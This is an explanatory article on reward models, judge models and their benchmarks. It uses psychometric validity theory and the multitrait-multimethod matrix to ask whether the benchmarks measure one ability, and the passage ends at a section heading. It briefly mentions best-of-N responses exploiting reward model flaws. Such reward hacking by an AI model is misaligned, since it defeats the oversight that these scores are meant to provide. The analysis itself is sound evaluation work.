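# Do reward model benchmarks measure the same thing?

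## Reward models, judge models and the benchmarks that test them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt, with higher scores for better responses. Developers of large language models use these scores to train chatbots and to choose among candidate answers. A judge model is a general-purpose language model instructed to rate a response or compare two. Both are oversight models, a wider class that includes every model people use to check another model's outputs or actions, such as monitors.

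Since 2023, researchers have published about a dozen benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with known answers) to test how well reward models and judge models score responses. The benchmarks often rank the same models differently. Nobody can tell from the rankings alone whether the benchmarks measure one property or several, or largely reflect their own testing methods.

### How a reward model learns to score

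No formula captures what makes a good summary or poem. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how early researchers rewarded text generators for sharing words with a reference text and got clumsy language that scored well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began with games and robotics in 2017 and was applied to text summarisation by 2020. It replaced word overlap with a learned model of human judgement.

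The raw material is comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. The choice is a preference label: a record of which response a person, or a model standing in for a person, liked better. Many such choices make up a training set of trios, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams. In the form that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) give in *RewardBench*, the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

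$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Suppose the two responses score 2 and 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the first response should win with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. A single score therefore means nothing on its own.

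Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$ over the trios. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second, so it is about four times as large when the model's ranking disagrees with the annotator's.

A reward model is usually a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model, according to the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Such models remain the standard source of rewards in RLHF, although *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes the drawback that a single number has to represent many kinds of preference. Some language models also yield a score without a scoring layer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on chosen and rejected responses,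 and Lambert and colleagues derive a reward by comparing a response's probability under the trained model with its probability under the original model.

### How a judge model differs

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of judge models and described three ways to use them. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics. On ten maths questions, each judged in both answer orders, a reference cut GPT-4's grading failures from 14 to 3 out of 20.

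A prompted judge needs no preference data, since whoever writes the prompt sets the standard. However, when a judge compares two responses, the order in which they are presented often affects its verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Order has no effect on a standard reward model, because it scores each response separately.

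The line between the two kinds of model has blurred. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *RRC* (2026) both divide reward models into discriminative ones, which output a bare number, and generative ones, which produce a judgement as text. A generative reward model is in effect a judge whose verdicts feed into training. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, already saw the two lines of research converging, and rubrics have brought them closer still. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. In the scheme that *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out, an evaluator scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum

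$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

With a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on clarity, a response that scores 1 and 0.5 earns a reward of 0.85.

### What people use the scores for

The policy is the language model that developers train or sample with the help of a reward model. Best-of-N selection, the simpler of the two main uses of a reward model, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the user receives the response with the highest score, $\arg\max_j r_j$. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one response is good. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) points out that it also makes it more likely that a response exploits a flaw in the reward model.

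In reinforcement learning, the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Training depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, whereas best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training separately from their accuracy.

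Frick and colleagues hold that the final test of a reward model is whether RLHF with it produces a good language model. That test requires a full training run for each candidate reward model. Benchmarks exist because they avoid these runs and need only the reward model's scores on responses already collected and labelled.

### From scores to a benchmark result

The most common measure is accuracy on pairs, which is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. The size of the difference between the scores doesn't affect the result. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which names quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a copy with the word "entanglement" in its place. A longer version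 of the wrong answer got 4.66. The model gets full credit for ranking the correct answer above the short wrong one by 0.01, but none when the correct answer is paired with the long one.

Some benchmarks put one right response among several wrong ones. Malik and colleagues use one right response in four, which lowers the chance level to 25%. The same reward model will usually score lower on this format than on pairs. If it ranked the right response above each wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the items right. The comparisons are not quite independent, since all three involve the same right response. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses both formats on the same material. GPT-4o, as a judge of helpfulness, was right on 81.5% of pairs and on 63.9% of lists, where it had to rank the best response above every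 other one.

Accuracy is hard to compare between tests with different chance levels, and Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between the judge and the labels, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each gives each verdict. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If the judge and the labels both split evenly between two options, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

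*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a much steeper drop for MT-Bench, where 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction alone cannot explain that drop. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the agreement figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie. The original MT-Bench figures support this explanation. For answers to the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. Chance agreement with ties is 33%, so 66% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.49. The treatment of ties can therefore change reported agreement by almost twenty points even when the judge's verdicts stay the same.

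### How the benchmarks are built

What a benchmark measures depends heavily on what its labels record. MT-Bench, RMB and the human-preference half of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations, by Frick and colleagues) use preference labels, though RMB's preferences come from GPT-4. Other benchmarks use correctness labels, which mark the response that is right by a checkable standard such as a unit test or a reference answer. LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, falls between the two. They objected that annotators in earlier datasets agreed with each other only about two-thirds of the time, so they kept or rewrote items until one response objectively followed the instruction better, and set the labels themselves. Experts then agreed on 94% of the items.

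Benchmarks produce their wrong responses in very different ways. The easiest chat items in RewardBench pair a strong model's answer with one from a much weaker model. Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model can pass such items by recognising the strong model's style. For RM-Bench, they had GPT-4o write most of the chosen and rejected responses, and they planted factual errors in the rejected chat answers. They then produced a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting of every response. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one.

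Tan and colleagues used mistakes that a model made on its own. They sampled several answers to each exam, puzzle or coding question from one model and kept the questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. The correctness half of PPE was built similarly, with 32 answers per prompt. In LLMBar, many of the wrong responses are polished answers to a slightly different instruction, and the benchmark excludes candidates that a set of ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right.

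Scoring rules differ in smaller ways too. JudgeBench presents each pair to a judge in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as errors, so a judge that picks at random scores 25%, while a reward model that assigns random scores gets 50%. Ties, one of the six domains of RewardBench 2, has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

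| Benchmark | Year | Items | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Labels set by | Format | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues | 2023 | 80 two-turn questions; about 3,000 expert votes | The authors | 6 models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 | 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students | Pair, ties allowed | Conversation and instruction following in chatbots; the votes test how well judges match human preference |
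| LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues | 2023 | 419 pairs (100 natural, 319 adversarial) | Existing preference and instruction datasets | Several models, dataset references, some text by hand | The authors | Pair | Whether a judge can pick out the response that follows the instruction |
| RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues | 2024 | 2,985 trios | Mostly existing test sets, among them AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and LLMBar | Many models; human-written answers and code | Source datasets, with human verification | Pair | Performance on challenging chat, reasoning and safety queries |
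| RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues | 2024 | 1,327 prompts, each with 3 right and 3 wrong responses | AlpacaEval, HumanEvalPack, MATH, safety test sets | GPT-4o; an uncensored Llama model for harmful replies | Human annotators; unit tests and reference answers | Pair, in nine style combinations | Sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style |
| RMB, Zhou and colleagues | 2024 | 3,197 prompts; over 18,000 pairs | Real users, mainly from the chat corpus WildChat | 14 models | GPT-4, on a five-point scale | Pair; one winner against a list of losers | Whether a reward model can stand in for human preferences across 49 scenarios |
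| PPE, human preference, Frick and colleagues | 2024 | 16,038 pairs | Users of Chatbot Arena, a site for blind model comparisons | 20 models | 6,120 users of the site | Pair | Agreement with real-world human preference |
| PPE, correctness, Frick and colleagues | 2024 | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus, IFEval | 4 models; each set of 32 from one model | The source benchmarks' automatic checks | Best of up to 32; pairs | Telling right from wrong among samples from one model |
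| JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues | 2024 | 350 pairs (270 more in a second set) | MMLU-Pro, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o (second set: Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Automatic checks, with GPT-4o-mini as a second check | Pair, in both orders for judges | Telling factually and logically correct responses from incorrect ones |
| RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | 2025 | 1,865 prompts | About 70% unreleased user prompts from WildChat; a safety dataset; the authors | 20 models; some human-written | Varies by domain: language models, program checks, majority votes, manual review | One right in four, except Ties | Accuracy across six domains, as a guide to later use |

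The benchmarks also share material. Of the 456 items in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, 419 are the full LLMBar dataset and the other 37 come from MT-Bench. RM-Bench reuses many of RewardBench's prompts with new responses. JudgeBench and the correctness half of PPE both draw on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions. Two of these benchmarks can therefore agree without being independent tests.

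### Comparing two rankings

To measure how closely two benchmarks agree, researchers score the same models on both and compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so unlike Pearson's, it doesn't depend on whether one model leads another by twenty points or by a fraction of a point. Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's formula applied to the ranks. Kendall's is the number of pairs of models that the two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, Spearman's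 correlation is 0.8 and Kendall's is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

Published comparisons of benchmarks range from close agreement to large differences in ranking. Norman and colleagues found that one judge model ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Two benchmarks might rank the same models differently for three reasons. The first is random error in the scores, since a different sample of items or a second run could have produced another order. The second is the method of testing, because the format, the origin of the responses, the kind of label or the scoring rule may favour some models regardless of how well they judge. The third is a real difference in ability, where the benchmarks test different skills and the models are good at different ones.

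## What it would mean for benchmarks to measure the same thing

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Nobody can observe either property directly, and two tests with the same name can rank the same people differently. Psychologists call such a property a "construct". *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and expect to show in their test performance. Reward model benchmarks test reward models and judge models instead of people, and the attribute might be the ability to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

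If a developer only wanted to know how a reward model does on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, accuracy on those pairs would be the whole answer, and no construct would be needed. Developers usually want to know more than that. Cronbach and Meehl held that a test needs construct validation whenever no outcome and no defined body of content fully captures the quality of interest. A full RLHF run does not provide such an outcome, because its result also depends on the policy, the algorithm and the prompts, and somebody still has to judge the trained policy with another benchmark or another group of annotators, which needs checking too. Cronbach and Meehl borrowed the phrase "infinite frustration" for this search for an ever more ultimate standard.

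### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe, a system they called a nomological network. Their example is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety, unlike ambition, also explains the results of further studies, in which the test's scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

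On this account, two tests measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room in entirely different ways, but they call both temperature because one theory covers them. A benchmark of paired exam answers and a benchmark with 32 sampled answers per prompt could likewise measure the same ability. To show that they do, their makers would have to state what the ability implies and test it. For instance, a reward model with the ability should pick more correct answers in best-of-N selection, and it should not score a wrong answer much higher because it is padded with detail.

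Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests don't correlate as predicted, the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct could be wrong. They also saw that people who define a construct differently cannot rely on the same validation. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean physical assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince only the second. Developers who disagree about whether a polite refusal is "helpful" have the same problem.

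Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of what scores mean and how people act on them, not of the test itself. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's rulebook, similarly tie validity to how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use (quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World*, 2021). The claim "RewardBench is valid" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an interpretation and a use. An accuracy of 85% might justify concluding that a reward model detects factual errors in short answers, but not that training with it will produce a good chatbot.

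Messick named two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A benchmark of single-turn questions has this problem if people read its scores as a measure of judgement in long conversations. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning consistent differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. In a history exam, hard prose lowers the marks of poor readers who know their history, and clues in the format of an item raise the marks of people who don't. Similarly, a judge model that recognises the better answer can still lose the point by reporting its verdict in the wrong format, and a reward model can gain points by recognising a strong model's style. Liu and colleagues raised this last objection to the easy chat items in RewardBench.

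Whether a trait is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power", a broader goal in American teaching standards. Similarly, a reward model's preference for neat headings causes mistakes on a test of correctness but improves its score on a test of human preference if the annotators also like neat headings.

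*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter and simpler condition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of validity, but they do not constitute it. To show that a benchmark meets this condition, its makers would study how reward models arrive at their scores. They could change only the correctness of a response to see whether the score changes, then change only its style to see whether the score stays the same. RM-Bench comes fairly close to this because it includes both correct and incorrect answers at each of three levels of elaboration.

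The causal account has a limit. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* argues that a latent variable, such as an ability inferred from test scores, can cause differences between individuals without causing anything within a single individual. An "ability to judge correctness" inferred from the scores of fifty reward models might therefore explain why some do better than others, but it need not correspond to a mechanism inside any one of them.

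Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, started from the decision that somebody wants to make. The steps from a score to a conclusion or an action form an interpretive argument, and validating the interpretation means finding out whether each step is plausible. When a developer picks a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The reward model would be about as accurate on other prompts of the same kind.
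2. It would be about as accurate on responses from the developer's own policy, which may make different mistakes from the models that supplied the benchmark's responses.
3. Greater accuracy on those responses would produce a better policy after training.

Fresh items can test the first step, and newly labelled responses can test the second, but testing the third requires training runs. Kane wanted researchers to focus on the most doubtful step. He complained that the usual advice led them to collect whatever evidence was convenient, which could look encouraging without resolving the main doubt.

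The same evidence can establish validity on one account but not on another. Suppose a benchmark ranked reward models in exactly the order of the policies they trained, but only because both rankings followed the size of the underlying language model. On Kane's account, the scores would be valid for choosing among reward models of different sizes, as long as the relation held. On the causal account, the benchmark would not measure the ability to judge responses. This matters in practice because a developer choosing between two reward models of the same size would learn nothing from such a benchmark.

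### What a good reward model might be good at

All of these accounts require a definition of the construct, and "a good reward model" is too loose to be one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level scheme from political science: a background concept with all its everyday meanings, a precise definition, a scoring procedure and the scores. Problems arise when researchers skip the definition. SummEval, a dataset of human ratings of summaries, defined fluency for its annotators as well-written, grammatical individual sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later studies that ran judge models on the same data. One used its own definition, with a three-point scale. Another kept the original wording but contrasted fluency with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third left fluency undefined.

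At least five constructs could stand behind the phrase "a good reward model".

| Candidate construct | What settles the right verdict | Closest existing tests | How it can part from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human preference | The choices of a particular group of people | MT-Bench votes; human-preference half of PPE | People may prefer a confident wrong answer |
| Telling right answers from wrong ones | A reference answer or a unit test | JudgeBench; correctness half of PPE | The right answer may be unpleasant to read |
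| Checking instructions | The text of the prompt | LLMBar; the IFEval prompts in PPE | A true and well-written answer may ignore the request |
| Applying a safety norm | A policy on which requests to refuse | Safety items in RewardBench and RM-Bench | A refusal may be right under one policy and wrong under another |
| Giving a useful training signal | The quality of the policy after training | No fixed set of items; it takes training runs | The result depends on the policy and the algorithm as well |

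The last candidate, whether a reward model gives a useful training signal, differs from the other four because it also depends on the policy and the algorithm. Given a fixed standard, a reward model's accuracy at spotting wrong answers depends only on that model and a set of responses. But the same reward model may improve a weak policy a great deal and a strong one not at all, because it can't distinguish the strong policy's good answers from its better ones.

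Two reward models with identical accuracy can also have different effects on a policy during training. Suppose one scores four responses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the other scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.0. Both rank the responses in the same order, so they get the same results on pairs and in best-of-4 selection. But some training algorithms make a response more probable if it scores above its group's average and less probable if it scores below. The average is 0.25 under the first reward model and 1.15 under the second, so the third response, which scores 0.3 under both, would become more probable with the first and less probable with the second.

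### Causes and composites

In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh pointed out that the sentence "scores on test X measure attribute Y" has no settled meaning until someone chooses a measurement model. For reward models, the most important choice is between a reflective construct, which causes its indicators, and a formative construct, which consists of them.

Temperature is reflective. It makes the mercury rise in every thermometer in a room, and so the thermometers agree. In symbols, each indicator $x_i$ depends on the construct $\eta$ with a strength $\lambda_i$, called a loading, plus an error of its own:

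$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + e_i$$

If all the variables have a variance of 1 and the construct is the only thing the indicators share, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. Two good indicators with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. If two indicators correlate at only 0.10, at least one loading is no higher than 0.32, and the construct explains at most 10% of that indicator's variance. A low correlation therefore counts against the claim that both indicators measure the construct well.

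The Apgar score is formative. Moments after a birth, a doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour) and adds them up:

$$C = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

A baby can have a strong heartbeat and blue skin without this counting against the validity of the Apgar score. The signs may correlate, but the total would mean just as much if they didn't. Leaving out one sign would change what the total stands for, whereas removing one thermometer from a room doesn't change what temperature is. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argued that high correlations among a test's items support its validity only if the theory of the trait predicts them.

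Overall "reward model quality" is more like the Apgar score. A leaderboard typically averages accuracy over sections such as chat, reasoning and safety, so adding a section changes what the average represents. A developer can train a reward model on more safety comparisons and raise its safety accuracy without changing its accuracy on mathematics. The average then goes up even though no quality shared by all the sections has improved. Reward models that do well on one section may well do well on others, which would suggest a common cause, but that cause could be the capability or size of the underlying language model and have little to do with reward modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a dominant factor of this kind, apparently a stand-in for model size, in scores on general language model benchmarks.

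The narrower constructs are better candidates for the reflective reading. If telling right answers from wrong ones is a single ability, it should raise scores on both JudgeBench and the correctness half of PPE. A low correlation between those two would count against at least one of them or against the idea of a single ability. A low correlation between JudgeBench and the human-preference half of PPE would not have the same implication, because there is no need to assume that one ability produces both scores.

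Even if quality is a composite, a benchmark still needs validation. Otherwise, any collection of unrelated scores would pass. Under the causal definition of validity, a test can't measure a composite, because a total cannot cause the parts that make it up. A composite has to be justified by its usefulness instead, as the Apgar score is because it identifies newborns who need immediate care. Somebody also has to choose and defend the weights. Suppose reward model P scores 90 on correctness and 70 on safety, and Q scores 75 and 88. With equal weights, Q wins by 81.5 to 80. With a weight of 0.6 on correctness, P wins by 82 to 80.2. Neither ranking contains a measurement error, and the two weightings suit developers with different priorities.

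### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Even when two benchmarks claim to measure the same narrow ability, their correlation depends on both that ability and how each benchmark tests it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a trait-method unit, which combines a trait (one of the constructs under study) with a procedure for measuring it. Scores differ partly because test-takers differ in the trait and partly because they respond differently to the procedure.

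Agreement between tests is stronger evidence that they measure the same thing when the tests have less in common. Campbell and Fiske used "reliability" for agreement between very similar methods of measuring a trait and "validity" for agreement between very different methods, with many cases in between. Running the same judge model twice on the same items is at the reliability end. Comparing two halves of JudgeBench is a little closer to validity, and comparing JudgeBench with a test that uses different questions, responses and scoring rules is closer still.

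Their procedure is to measure each of several traits by each of several methods and to put all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They then look for four things:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. These correlations are higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
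3. They are also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

The first is evidence of convergent validity, which is agreement between tests of the same trait. The rest bear on discriminant validity, which requires tests of different traits to agree less. Campbell and Fiske found that real data seldom met all four. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, while the rating and the test of the same trait correlated between 0.10 and 0.16. The full matrix suggests that the raters formed one general impression of each child and marked every trait accordingly. Someone who saw only the ratings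 might have concluded that courteous children are honest. Judge models may do something similar to the raters when they score one response on several criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which judge models often confused fluency with relevance.

A test can fail by agreeing too closely with tests of other abilities, as well as by agreeing too little with tests of the same ability. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence" alongside a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske arranged six of the subtests in a matrix, with memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the methods. The three social subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, while social and alertness subtests that used different methods correlated at 0.29 to 0.40, so the data gave no reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate ability. A benchmark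 of safety judgement would fail in the same way if it agreed with mathematics benchmarks as closely as with other safety benchmarks.

A matrix can look well designed even when all its tests share a method. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with both verbal and pictorial questions. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor explained 61% of the systematic variance, the verbal or pictorial form 21.5%, and the subject 11.5%. The general factor might have been practical knowledge common to both subjects. But all the questions were also multiple-choice, and people differ in motivation and test-taking skill. If every test in the matrix has these features, no analysis can remove their influence. Reward model benchmarks present the same risk when they all use pairs of responses, or when the same few language models wrote most of the text.

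Whether something counts as a trait or a method effect depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Some psychologists study people's tendency to agree with every statement, while others try to keep it from distorting their questionnaires. Likewise, a preference for long answers is the trait of interest in a study of length bias but a source of error in a test of correctness.

When two tests of the same trait do not agree at all, Campbell and Fiske offer three explanations. Both tests may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. For two correctness benchmarks, the third explanation would mean that spotting a bug in a program and spotting a false date are separate skills, both called correctness. Such a disagreement can improve the theory even if both tests are kept.

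### Dividing a score into trait, method and error

A simple model shows what the matrix can reveal. Let $x_{ij}$ be a reward model's score on a test of trait $i$ by method $j$:

$$x_{ij} = T_i + M_j + E_{ij}$$

Here $T_i$ is the reward model's standing on the trait, $M_j$ is the advantage or disadvantage it gets from the method, and $E_{ij}$ is random error. Assume that the three parts are unrelated to one another. Suppose that, across reward models, the trait accounts for 0.5 of the variance in scores, the method for 0.3 and error for 0.2. The total variance is 1, so the correlation between two different tests is

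$$r = 0.5\,\rho_T + 0.3\,\rho_M$$

where $\rho_T$ is the correlation between the two traits and $\rho_M$ the correlation between the two method effects. Each is 1 when the tests have the same trait or the same method. Random error adds nothing, because it is independent from test to test.

Suppose reward models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones correlates at 0.4 with their ability to check whether a response follows instructions. Suppose also that these two traits are measured by two methods, comparing a pair of responses and picking the one right response out of four, and that the methods' effects on scores are unrelated.

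| Comparison | Contribution of traits | Contribution of methods | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 |

A test of correctness with pairs correlates at 0.5 both with another test of correctness and with a test of instruction checking with pairs. These data meet Campbell and Fiske's second criterion, since 0.5 is higher than 0.2, but not the third. A researcher who saw only one correlation of 0.5 could not tell whether a shared trait or a shared method had produced it. Two tests with the same method would also correlate at 0.5 if they measured the same trait and the method had no effect, or if their traits were unrelated and the method accounted for half the variance.

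The three correlations together are enough to separate the shares of score variance that come from the trait, the method and random error. Scores for the same trait measured by different methods correlate at 0.5, which is the trait's share. Scores for different traits measured by different methods correlate at 0.2, so the traits themselves correlate at 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. Measuring both traits by the same method raises the correlation between their scores from 0.2 to 0.5, and the increase of 0.3 is the method's share. The trait and method shares add up to 0.8, which is the correlation we would expect between two sets of scores if we ran the same test on the reward models again with fresh random error. The remaining 0.2 is the share from error.

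This calculation assumes that the methods are unrelated. If their effects correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both benchmarks use responses from the same language model, the correlation between measures of the same trait by different methods rises to 0.65, and the correlation between measures of different traits by different methods rises to 0.35. A researcher who still assumed unrelated methods would estimate the trait's share at 0.65 and the method's share at 0.15, half its true size. But the gap between the two correlations stays at 0.30. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske thought that researchers could usually hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement on a trait beyond what the methods share.

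A study cannot isolate an influence that it never varies. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this with a single judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked short science answers against checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. With one judge and one prompt, the coefficient mostly described the collection of answers, so it was not a measure of the judge's own reliability.

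### Fitting the model to real tests

The worked example gives every test the same shares of trait, method and error. Real tests differ, so psychologists usually fit a more flexible version by confirmatory factor analysis:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{ij} T_i + \gamma_{ij} M_j + E_{ij}$$

Each test now has its own trait loading $\lambda_{ij}$ and method loading $\gamma_{ij}$. Traits may correlate with each other, and so may methods. The researcher decides in advance which trait and method each test belongs to, and software estimates the values that best reproduce the observed correlations. A poor fit is evidence against the proposed arrangement.

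The extra freedom means more unknowns to estimate. Two traits measured by two methods make four tests, which yield four variances and six covariances, or ten numbers in all. The model has fourteen unknowns: four trait loadings, four method loadings, four error variances, one correlation between the traits and one between the methods. Ten numbers can't determine fourteen unknowns without further assumptions, however much data is collected. With three traits and three methods, there are 45 numbers and 33 unknowns.

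Even with enough numbers, this model may not produce an answer. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, call it the conceptual "gold standard" but report that it often breaks down in practice. The software may find no solution, or return an impossible negative error variance, even with artificial data built to fit the model. Researchers can make the model more stable by forbidding correlations between methods or by dropping one method factor, but then they assume part of what they wanted to find out. Experts haven't agreed on a best version. As a middle way, Marsh and colleagues use several indicators of each trait-method combination to remove random error from the correlations, then use formal statistical tests to check Campbell and Fiske's criteria. They demonstrate this with data from 18,047 people.

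Nobody has thousands of reward models to test, so estimates of the correlation between benchmarks are imprecise. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judge models, and with 21 test-takers an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.77. A sample that small could easily fail to show the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 in the worked example. Campbell and Fiske had 124 people in their main dataset and called the sampling error "appreciable". With that many test-takers, the interval is still 0.35 to 0.62. Reward models built on the same base model also tend to resemble one another, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty unrelated test-takers.

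A larger obstacle is that the approach needs a crossed design, in which every trait is measured by every method. JudgeBench and the human-preference half of PPE differ in trait, response source and labels, so any of these could explain why they rank reward models differently. RMB presents the same material as both pairs and lists, but the two formats are only weakly independent because they share prompts and GPT-4's labels. Some combinations are impossible, since no unit test can establish what people like. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) also lacked a crossed design when they studied 56 general AI benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and had to adapt the criteria to whole groups of benchmarks.

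## How closely the benchmarks rank the same models

Without a crossed design, the closest substitute for Campbell and Fiske's matrix is a few published tables that score the same models on several benchmarks. One covers 21 judge models, another covers 17 reward models from a single laboratory, and a third covers 24 reward models from many developers. The papers focus on the scores and include little analysis of how the rankings relate, so the correlations in this section are new calculations from the tables. They are Spearman rank correlations unless stated otherwise, and tied models share the average of their ranks.

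### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

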